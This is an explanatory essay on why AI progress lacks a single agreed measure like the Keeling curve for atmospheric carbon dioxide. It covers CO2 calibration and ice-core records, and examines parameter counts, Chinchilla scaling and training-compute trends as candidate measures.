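# Why AI progress has no single measured quantity comparable to atmospheric carbon dioxide

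## What makes atmospheric carbon dioxide a single agreed quantity

Since 1958 climate scientists have tracked carbon dioxide in the atmosphere with one number, its concentration in parts per million (ppm). Their record is the Keeling curve, named after Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, who started it on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa. Researchers have charted progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by the size of models, the computation used to build or run them, the length of the tasks they can finish, and composite scores from many tests. Some of these charts are careful and widely read, but none has become the standard measure of AI progress.

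A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only parts of words. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, it learns to predict tokens in a large body of data. The loss is its average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Inference is running a trained model to answer a request. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models.

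Anyone can plot losses, FLOP counts and benchmark scores against time. Atmospheric carbon dioxide can be plotted too, but it is also a single agreed quantity, which nobody could have taken for granted in the 1950s.

### What Keeling measured

Before Keeling's work, the carbon dioxide content of the air seemed to vary by place and time, as Viste recounts in *Counting his years in CO2* (2026). Keeling developed a new way to measure it and tried it at widely spaced locations. According to the Open University's *The Keeling Curve*, the value was almost the same everywhere, apart from the daily and seasonal effect of nearby plants, so a single station could serve as a reference point for the planet. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* compares the first reading at Mauna Loa, 313 ppm on 29 March 1958, with the 432.0 ppm of May 2026.

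The quantity is a mole fraction, the number of carbon dioxide molecules in a given number of molecules of dry air. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) explains the choice. Both authors write from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that has kept a second record at Mauna Loa since 1974. Concentration in the strict sense, molecules per cubic metre, falls when air warms or rises, even if no carbon dioxide is removed. Water vapour also dilutes the gas. Air with 413 ppm of carbon dioxide when dry has only 400.6 ppm when water vapour makes up 3 per cent of it, a difference equal to about five years' growth at recent rates. The dry mole fraction changes only when something adds carbon dioxide to the air or removes it.

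No instrument reads this quantity off directly. Until April 2019 NOAA's analyser at Mauna Loa measured how much infrared light a stream of dried air absorbed. Its replacement sends a laser beam back and forth between mirrors, switches the laser off and times how quickly the remaining light dies away, at a wavelength that carbon dioxide absorbs and at one that it does not. The output depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide in the chamber, so staff have to translate it into a mole fraction. They use five cylinders of air whose carbon dioxide content they already know, ranging from about 350 to 430 ppm, and one reference cylinder whose content they need not know. Let d be the difference between the analyser's output for a sample and its output for the reference cylinder. The five known cylinders then fix the coefficients of a curve,

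mole fraction = c₀ + c₁d + c₂d²,

and the curve converts the readings of outside air. Staff refit it about every two weeks. They run the reference gas every hour to cancel any drift, and they also pass "target" cylinders through the system as if their content were unknown, to see whether the right value comes out.

The five cylinders get their values, through intermediate sets, from 15 primary cylinders that NOAA keeps for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). About every year and a half, laboratory staff let air from a primary cylinder into a vessel of about six litres and calculate the amount of gas from its pressure, temperature and volume. They then freeze the carbon dioxide out with liquid nitrogen, let it warm in a tiny vessel of known volume, and calculate its amount in the same way, correcting for the nitrous oxide that freezes with it. The mole fraction is the amount of carbon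 dioxide divided by the amount of air. Tans and Thoning put the accuracy of this scale at 0.10 ppm. The method does not use the absorption of light, and the meaning of 400 ppm does not depend on any carbon dioxide analyser.

Other laboratories have made compatible scales by a different method, weighing a little pure carbon dioxide and mixing it into a weighed quantity of air that contains none. Scripps still runs its own programme on Mauna Loa, with its own calibration scale, type of analyser and rules for choosing which readings to keep. Between 1974 and 2019, the monthly averages from Scripps and NOAA differed by 0.07 ppm on average. NOAA (2024) uses the typical spread between the two programmes' annual averages, 0.12 ppm, as the uncertainty of its own annual averages. The same file gives 315.98 ppm for 1959, the first full year. The Scripps series that Betts, Jones and colleagues use in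 *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026* gives 427.0 ppm for 2025, with the December value still provisional. The rise over those 66 years is about 900 times the uncertainty of a single annual average.

### Why one mountain can stand for the globe

Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough for winds to mix it around the planet. Smoke and water vapour do not, so a single station could never have produced a Keeling curve for either. The mixing is imperfect, and the northern hemisphere, where people burn most of the coal, oil and gas, has slightly more carbon dioxide than the southern. Growing plants also draw the level down every summer. At Mauna Loa the monthly average fell from 430.2 ppm in May 2025 to 424.1 ppm in September, a drop of more than two years' growth. An annual average removes this seasonal swing.

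The observatory stands at 3,400 metres among miles of bare lava, with no soil or vegetation close by to affect the readings. NOAA still excludes many hours of data. It leaves out 11 am to 7 pm, because warm air flows up the slope during the day from the greener parts of the island. It also leaves out hours in which the reading varies by more than 0.30 ppm, and most hours that differ from the one before by more than 0.25 ppm. In 2014, 37.9 per cent of all hours met these criteria. NOAA publishes the excluded hours with flags, so that anyone can make a different selection. Scripps applies different rules and gets nearly the same curve, which is evidence that the curve's smoothness is not a product of NOAA's rules.

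Measurements from sites other than Mauna Loa provide a stronger check. NOAA computes a global average from remote sites, mostly at sea level, where the wind blows in off the ocean and the air is representative of a large volume of the atmosphere. The WMO's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) gives an average of 426.8 ppm for 2025, based on data from 179 stations (Enerdata, *WMO reports record greenhouse gas concentrations in 2025*, 2026). The Mauna Loa average was 427.0 ppm. The rise since 2024 was 2.8 ppm in the WMO average and 2.68 ppm at Mauna Loa.

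### What the numbers allow one to say

Numbers support different statements depending on the scale they come from, and temperature is the usual example. Sorting days into cold, mild and hot gives an ordinal scale, which ranks the days but does not measure the distances between them, so the labels 1, 2 and 3 would serve as well as 1, 5 and 90. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but zero is only the point where water freezes, so a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10. In Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, and the ratio is 1.36 instead of 2. The kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. On it the two days are at about 293 and 283, so the warmer one is 3.5 per cent hotter.

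An ordinal scale keeps its meaning under any change that preserves order, an interval scale only under x → ax + b, and a ratio scale only under x → ax, where a > 0.

Parts per million is a ratio scale, because 0 ppm means no carbon dioxide at all. Climate reporting often relies on this true zero. The WMO's annual bulletin, as reported in Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026), puts the 2025 level at 53 per cent above that of 1750, a percentage that would be meaningless without a true zero. The Xinhua article also reports that yearly growth has tripled, from 0.8 ppm in the 1960s to 2.4 ppm in the decade to 2020. An interval scale would be enough for that comparison, which only requires a ppm to be the same amount at 320 as at 400.

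Parts per million measures the concentration of carbon dioxide, however, not the warming it causes. Warming rises roughly with the logarithm of the concentration, so an extra ten ppm causes less warming when the concentration is already high. Similarly, training an AI model with twice as many FLOP takes exactly twice as much arithmetic, but the model is not necessarily twice as capable, and "twice as capable" may not mean anything.

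### The joins in the record

The Keeling curve has been through changes of both instrument and reference scale, though enthusiasts for an AI equivalent sometimes picture it as one unbroken series from one instrument. The analyser changed in 2019, and the reference scale has also been revised. NOAA found that the WMO's 2007 scale gave values about 0.2 ppm higher than its predecessors for air from the 1980s, a difference that had fallen to zero by 2006. Because the stations had kept the raw voltages, NOAA could recompute the old values.

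The measurement site also moved after Mauna Loa erupted in November 2022 and lava buried more than a mile of the access road. NOAA and Scripps set up measurements on Maunakea, about 21 miles to the north, and the NOAA series uses Maunakea values from December 2022 to 4 July 2023. Scripps was back at Mauna Loa by 9 March 2023. According to CO2.Earth's *2022 Mauna Loa Eruption and Interruption of Leading CO2 Signal*, the two programmes planned to keep the Maunakea instruments running for about a year after the return to compare the sites over the same months.

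The record's largest splice, a join between two series measured in different ways, is at 1958. Any chart that goes back to the Industrial Revolution, or to the year 1000, shows carbon dioxide measured in air from Antarctic ice up to that date and in the open atmosphere afterwards. The Scripps CO2 Program's *Merged Ice-Core Record*, for example, joins data from Law Dome, a coastal ice sheet in East Antarctica, to the average of Mauna Loa and the South Pole.

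The two halves of the carbon dioxide record can be joined because they measure the same thing. As snow builds up at Law Dome, it turns to ice and traps small bubbles of air. *Revised records of atmospheric trace gases CO2, CH4, N2O, and δ13C-CO2* (Rubino, Etheridge and colleagues, 2019) describes how the air is extracted. The laboratory cools about a kilogram of ice to −80 °C, puts it in an evacuated steel container with a perforated inner cylinder and shakes it for ten minutes, which releases about 70 millilitres of air. A gas chromatograph then measures the mole fraction of carbon dioxide in dry air, in ppm, on the WMO's scale. To check whether the procedure adds or loses any gas, the laboratory grows ice without bubbles, injects air of known composition and repeats the procedure.

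The ice core record overlaps with direct measurements, which began in 1958, by twenty years. *Historical CO2 Records from the Law Dome* (Etheridge, Steele and colleagues, 1998) covers the years 1006 to 1978. A third source is air from firn, which is packed snow whose pores have not yet closed. Firn air from one Law Dome site dates back to about 1940. Rubino and colleagues report that ice, firn and modern atmospheric records agree closely, and *Atmospheric gas concentrations over the past century measured in air from firn* (Battle, Bender and colleagues, 1996) found that firn air at the South Pole confirmed the histories from ice cores. The Scripps CO2 Program's *Observed Global CO2 Fluxes* could therefore combine the ice core and direct series "without adjustment" and drop the ice values after 1958 because they were no longer needed. The ice and firn records also provide a check on Keeling's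 measurements for the years before 1974, when his was the only continuous record on Mauna Loa.

The older half of the record, which comes from ice cores, is the weaker one. Air moves about in firn before the bubbles close, so each sample blends several years and the record smooths away short-lived changes. Greenland ice has yielded no reliable carbon dioxide record because impurities in the ice produce the gas. A core from West Antarctica averages 3 ppm higher than Law Dome. The cause is unsettled, but Rubino and colleagues suspect that the West Antarctic ice produces a little of the gas. A 3 ppm discrepancy is serious for research on the seventeenth-century carbon cycle, but it is only about 2 per cent of the rise of nearly 150 ppm since 1750.

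### Five tests

From this case one can draw five tests for any quantity that is to play the same part in another field.

1. The quantity has a definition apart from any instrument. "Carbon dioxide molecules per million molecules of dry air" mentions no analyser. A score that means only "the result on this test" would fail.
2. It stays the same quantity throughout the record. Instruments, sites and calibration scales may all change, provided that old and new values measure one thing and that someone has compared them where they overlap.
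3. Independent methods reproduce it. A repeat of the same procedure by the same people is not enough. Scripps and NOAA differ in calibration, equipment and selection rules, and ice-core laboratories differ from both in nearly everything.
4. Its scale is at least an interval scale, so that a given step means the same amount early and late in the record. Without this, talk of acceleration or slowdown has no content.
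5. One value can stand for the whole. For carbon dioxide the atmosphere does the averaging, and a single mountain comes within a fraction of a ppm of 179 stations.

The tests don't establish whether a quantity is relevant. The number of letters in the names of all AI models would pass most of them, but it would not be a useful measure of AI progress. Carbon dioxide matters because it warms the planet, which we know from physics, independently of the Keeling curve. We therefore need to check how well any AI quantity meets the tests, and also whether, and for how long, it moved together with what models could do.

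Climate science has no single measure of the climate. Besides carbon dioxide, the WMO tracks methane, which in 2025 stood 167 per cent above its 1750 level, and nitrous oxide, which stood 26 per cent above, and climate scientists keep separate records of temperature. The Keeling curve is also a poor gauge of emissions from one year to the next. In 2020 the pandemic cut emissions worldwide, but the carbon dioxide level at Mauna Loa still rose by 2.52 ppm. Betts and colleagues explain that how strongly land and oceans absorb carbon dioxide can dominate the change in a single year. The curve does measure the build-up of the most important man-made greenhouse gas, so the corresponding demand on AI would be one number for some central part of the subject rather than for all of it.

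### The comparison with AI

In February 2026, Jacob Steinhardt of the AI evaluation organisation Transluce argued that AI policy needs measurements that can guide it as carbon dioxide monitoring guided climate strategy. Steinhardt found the time horizon, a measure from the research non-profit METR, compelling. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. Steinhardt conceded that the choice of measure is less obvious for AI than for climate, where carbon dioxide was a natural choice because science had already made clear how emissions lead to warming. The essay's recommendations support this point, since they also include a second trend, the growth of the computation that developers use for training, which measures what goes into making models rather than what they can do.

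Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, object to part of Steinhardt's comparison. They point out that the vertical axis of METR's chart shows a statistical estimate, whereas the Keeling curve and Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) are based on direct measurements of something physical.

Carbon dioxide figures are estimated too, so estimation alone cannot be the problem. A value from Mauna Loa depends on a fitted curve and a set of selection rules, and the global average is an estimate. But the air over Hawaii holds a certain number of carbon dioxide molecules whether or not anyone fits a curve, and a better method would come closer to that number. In Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition, a time horizon exists only relative to a particular distribution of tasks. Better statistics would bring the estimate closer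 to the value for those tasks, and a different set of tasks could have a different value. Nguyen and Fithian also estimate how difficult the tasks are for AI, but that difficulty has no natural zero or unit. It is fixed only up to changes of the form ax + b, as Celsius is, and even that depends on their statistical model being right.

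## Parameter count

From about 2018 to 2022, the first number people quoted for a new language model was its parameter count. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, then reached 530 billion. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Romero (2023) described this growth as the dominant trend of the previous five or six years and noted that others had called it a Moore's law for large language models.

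### How to count parameters

All these models are transformers, stacks of layers in which a list of d numbers represents each token. A standard layer has an attention block, where each token takes in information from earlier ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The attention block contains four matrices of d × d numbers and the feed-forward block two of d × 4d. That makes 12d² parameters per layer, or

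N ≈ 12 × (number of layers) × d².

GPT-2 has 48 layers and d = 1,600, so N comes to 1.47 billion.

The formula leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 the table adds about 80 million parameters, or 5 per cent. In very small models it can have more parameters than the rest of the model combined. Researchers have differed on whether to include it, and the choice has affected their results.

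### Why developers made models bigger

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the race for size a quantitative basis. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and found that when neither data nor training time was the limit, loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Each doubling of the parameter count, N, lowered the loss by about 5 per cent. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with only 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of the 48-layer GPT-2 design, so N alone was a fair summary of a model's architecture.

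Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how model size and data should grow with computation, C. The best model size grew as C^0.73, and the amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger, train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens, and stop well before the loss levels off. Developers did roughly this, training GPT-3, Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) on about 300 billion tokens each.

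### Where the 6 in 6ND comes from

To process one token, a transformer multiplies almost every parameter by some number and adds the product to a running total. Those two operations per parameter make 2N FLOP per token for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Each matrix does two jobs there: it carries the error back to the previous layer, and it receives a correction for each of its own entries. Each job costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for D training tokens

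C ≈ 6ND.

The approximation 6ND ignores the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. For GPT-2, reading 1,024 tokens at a time, that part adds about 5 per cent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared 6ND with an itemised count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The itemised count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

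Training compute depends on both parameter count and the number of training tokens. A model with a quarter of the parameters takes the same compute if it trains on four times as many tokens, and Kaplan's power law for parameter count does not show which of the two models would be better.

### The Chinchilla experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest just over 16 billion, and each run used between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best way to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training data.

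"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) estimated how the best model size grows with training compute, C. One method trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another fixed nine compute budgets, between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones used up the budget after too few tokens. The best size grew as C^0.50 by the first method and C^0.49 by the second, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. As compute increases, parameters and training tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate.

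Finally, they fitted a formula to the final losses of the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never completely predictable. The other two terms measure the loss added by a limited number of parameters and by limited training data.

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, which they recovered from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original paper's charts.

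| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 (0.02) |

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit to two faults. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, as they later confirmed. Because of the early stop, they reported an uncertainty so small that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. For a model of Chinchilla's scale, the original formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the paper's other two methods. The corrected formula gives about 20, which agrees with both. The correction therefore left the practical advice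 unchanged, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that advice robust.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their advice and that of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how updates to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead attributes the difference to Kaplan's team leaving embedding parameters out of the count, combined with the small size of their models. If so, the choice of what to count as a parameter helped lead the industry to build models that were too big.

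The direct test was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann's team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its rival was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula the two runs cost

Gopher: 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Chinchilla: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Hoffmann and colleagues treat the training compute budgets of Gopher and Chinchilla as equal. They put Gopher's at 5.76 × 10²³ floating-point operations, but their more detailed count gives 6.3 × 10²³, about 9 per cent more. Estimates for a single run differ by up to 25 per cent.

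| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Megatron-Turing | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 175 | 280 | 530 | 70 |
| Training tokens (billions) | 300 | 300 | 270 | 1,400 |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 6ND (10²³ FLOP) | 3.2 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 5.9 |
| MMLU (%) | 43.9 | 60.0 | – | 67.6 |
| LAMBADA (%) | 76.2 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 80.8 |

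Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and lost on four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large mixed collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4. Chinchilla also outscored Megatron-Turing on three of four common-sense benchmarks, although Megatron-Turing had nearly eight times as many parameters and had used about 45 per cent more computation.

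In the corrected formula, limited data adds 0.132 to Gopher's predicted loss, while limited size adds only 0.050. For Chinchilla, limited data adds 0.075 and limited size 0.081, so the predicted total loss falls from 2.000 to 1.974. Chinchilla used 17 per cent more training compute, but this explains little of the improvement. Spread evenly over Gopher's parameters and tokens, the extra compute would have lowered the loss by about 0.005.

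Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a slightly different tokeniser, which may explain part of its advantage, and the comparison at this scale included only two runs. Still, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every measure with a quarter as many parameters. Parameter count had worked as a rough ranking of models while developers trained them on about 300 billion tokens each, because a larger model then also took more computation to train.

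Many developers have since gone far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio minimizes loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model uses about 2N FLOP for each token it reads or writes, so a company with millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model on more tokens.

### Total and active parameters

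The 2N rule assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block is split into many smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. Such a model has a total parameter count, which determines how much memory the parameters need, and an active count, the number used for each token, which determines most of the arithmetic.

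DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes both total and active parameter counts for its open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active parameters for the larger version, V4-Pro. Excluding attention, V4-Pro needs less than a third of GPT-3's arithmetic per token, although it has nine times as many parameters. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP using active parameters. Using total parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, which is 33 times too high. The ratio of tokens to parameters is about 21 by the total count, almost exactly Chinchilla's, and about 670 by the active count. Hoffmann and colleagues studied dense models, so their rule does not settle which ratio to use.

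Neither total nor active parameter count ranks models reliably. V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4, has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. After pretraining, it beat the company's older V3.2, which has more active parameters, on most of the company's benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares a model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, to four open-weight rivals with totals of 428 to 975 billion. The smallest of the five models came first on two benchmarks and second on eight more.

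### Smaller after GPT-4, then larger again

OpenAI has never disclosed the size of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The usual figure of about 1.8 trillion parameters comes from a leak. *The LLM Parameter Lie* (2026) traces it to the research firm SemiAnalysis and puts the active count at roughly 280 billion. In April 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman compared parameter counts to chip clock speeds, which phone buyers no longer care about. He said "I think we're at the end of the era" of giant models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO sees end of an era in number of parameters*.

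By late 2024 some of the best models were probably much smaller than GPT-4. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Erdil inferred these sizes from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil modelled how fast and cheaply the chips of the day could run models of various sizes, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, give or take a factor of two. Open-weight models, whose sizes are known, support the same conclusion. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both beat the original GPT-4 on a broad set of benchmarks.

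Erdil gave several reasons for the reversal. Demand after ChatGPT made running costs more important, Chinchilla had changed how developers divided their budgets, and developers had learned to train small models on the outputs of large ones. Erdil expected the shrinking to stop, and gave an 80 per cent chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4.

Among open-weight models, parameter counts did start growing again. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It activates 104 billion of them for each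 token, using 16 of its 896 experts, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is smaller, with a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Franzen (2026) covered it that October in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

Only poor estimates exist for the leading closed models of 2026. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, because a model has to store such facts in its parameters. Li fitted a line to the scores of open-weight models of known size and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. In an early version, Li estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence found that the code had raised negative scores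 to zero, which made small models look better than they were, and that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They took the drop as a sign that the method was fragile and did not offer 1.5 trillion as the true size. Li has since changed the scoring and now gives ranges of about a factor of three in either direction, which suggest that several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open-weight model of the time. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed from the memory of the companies' servers that GPT-5 had 300 to 900 billion parameters and Anthropic's Mythos about 10 trillion.

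### The count and the five tests

Total parameter count is defined without reference to any instrument and is measured on a ratio scale. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and get the same answer, apart from conventions such as the treatment of embeddings. The total has also remained the same quantity since 2018, although a chart that switched to active parameters when mixture-of-experts models arrived would combine two different quantities. Closed models, however, fail the test of independent reproduction, since two analyses of largely the same answers put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion and 1.5 trillion parameters. One value also cannot represent the whole field. In the second half of 2026, developers released models of 375 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters within months of each other, and no process averages these counts as the winds average carbon dioxide.

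Parameter count would be a poor guide to progress after 2022 even if every model's count were known. According to Scientific American, the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on the MMLU benchmark in 2022 had 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could score above that threshold. The estimated sizes of leading models fell between 2023 and 2024 while their scores rose.

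The relation between parameter count and recall of obscure facts has been steadier. Li found that for mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicts this recall better than the active count. Across 100 open-weight models, newer models recalled no more of these facts than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Benjamin and Lawrence, who criticized Li's size estimates, reran an earlier version of this comparison in several ways and got the same result each time.

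## Training compute

A parameter count leaves out how much data a model learned from. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act include some small examples. One language model had 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another had only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.7 times as much arithmetic as the larger model.

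Training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. For a dense language model with N parameters trained on D tokens, it is roughly 6ND. It also allows comparisons between very different systems. An image classifier, a Go program and a chatbot have no test in common, but training each of them involves additions and multiplications that can be counted. Charts of training compute can therefore start in the 1950s, decades before the benchmarks now in use.

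Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez argued in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute, and that only compute is easy to quantify. They chose to measure the compute used to train a single model, rather than the capacity of the largest data centre, because they thought it "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are".

### Two ways to estimate it

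Many developers do not publish the total, so outsiders estimate it. If they know the design of the model and the amount of data, they can count the operations for one training example and multiply by the number of examples. If they know the hardware, they can use

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. They lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. In *Estimation*, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent.

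Amodei and Hernandez worked out AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom, both ways. AlexNet needs 0.75 billion multiply-adds to process an image, each of which is two operations, and the backward pass triples the total. Its developers went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

(1.2 × 10⁶) × 90 × (0.75 × 10⁹) × 2 × 3 = 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

They also reported that training took five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. With an assumed utilisation of 33 per cent, that gives

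2 × (5.5 × 86,400) × (1.58 × 10¹²) × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI's published figure for the first calculation is slightly lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The close match depends partly on the assumed utilisation, since assuming 50 per cent would have given 7.5 × 10¹⁷. For another system on the chart, the two methods differed by 40 per cent. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

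Training compute is much harder to estimate for the leading closed models. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which correspond to 90 per cent intervals extending a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. The interval runs from one thirty-first of the estimate to 31 times it, nearly a thousandfold range.

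When even such reports are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves to models whose compute is known, then uses them to find the compute that would produce the scores in question. It warns users to exclude these estimates from any study of how compute relates to benchmarks, because such a study would partly be comparing the scores with themselves.

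### How fast it has grown

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 well-known systems and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. In a later addendum, other OpenAI researchers added older systems, starting with the perceptron of 1959, and found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012, close to Moore's law. They aimed only to get the order of magnitude right for these older systems.

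The fast trend soon ended. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and found that GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the earlier pace, GPT-3 would have used several hundred times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) tried to explain the discrepancy with a larger sample of 123 milestone systems published since 1952. They divided the record into a slow era before 2010, a fast deep learning era after it, and a separate group of "large-scale" models that began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and used two to three orders of magnitude more training compute than the existing trend. The first three rows of the table show these eras. The other rows divide the same data at different dates.

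| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) |
| Sept 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) |
| Sept 2012–Dec 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) |
| Sept 2012–Feb 2022 | All | 93 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
| Sept 2015–Dec 2017 | Large-scale | 7 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) |
| Dec 2017–Feb 2022 | Large-scale | 15 | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |

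Over the years that Amodei and Hernandez studied, the larger sample gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to their result. Adding four more years lengthens it to 5.7 months. Such differences become large over a decade, in which doubling every 3.7 months multiplies compute by about six billion and doubling every 9.9 months multiplies it by about 4,500.

The table may show a single trend that slowed after 2017, or it may show a second trend that a few rich companies started in 2015 and that earlier studies had mixed with the first. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second reading, partly because spending had jumped so sharply, but said they were not confident in the distinction. They had picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chosen a statistical cut-off to match. On either reading, the compute record already had breaks well before 2024.

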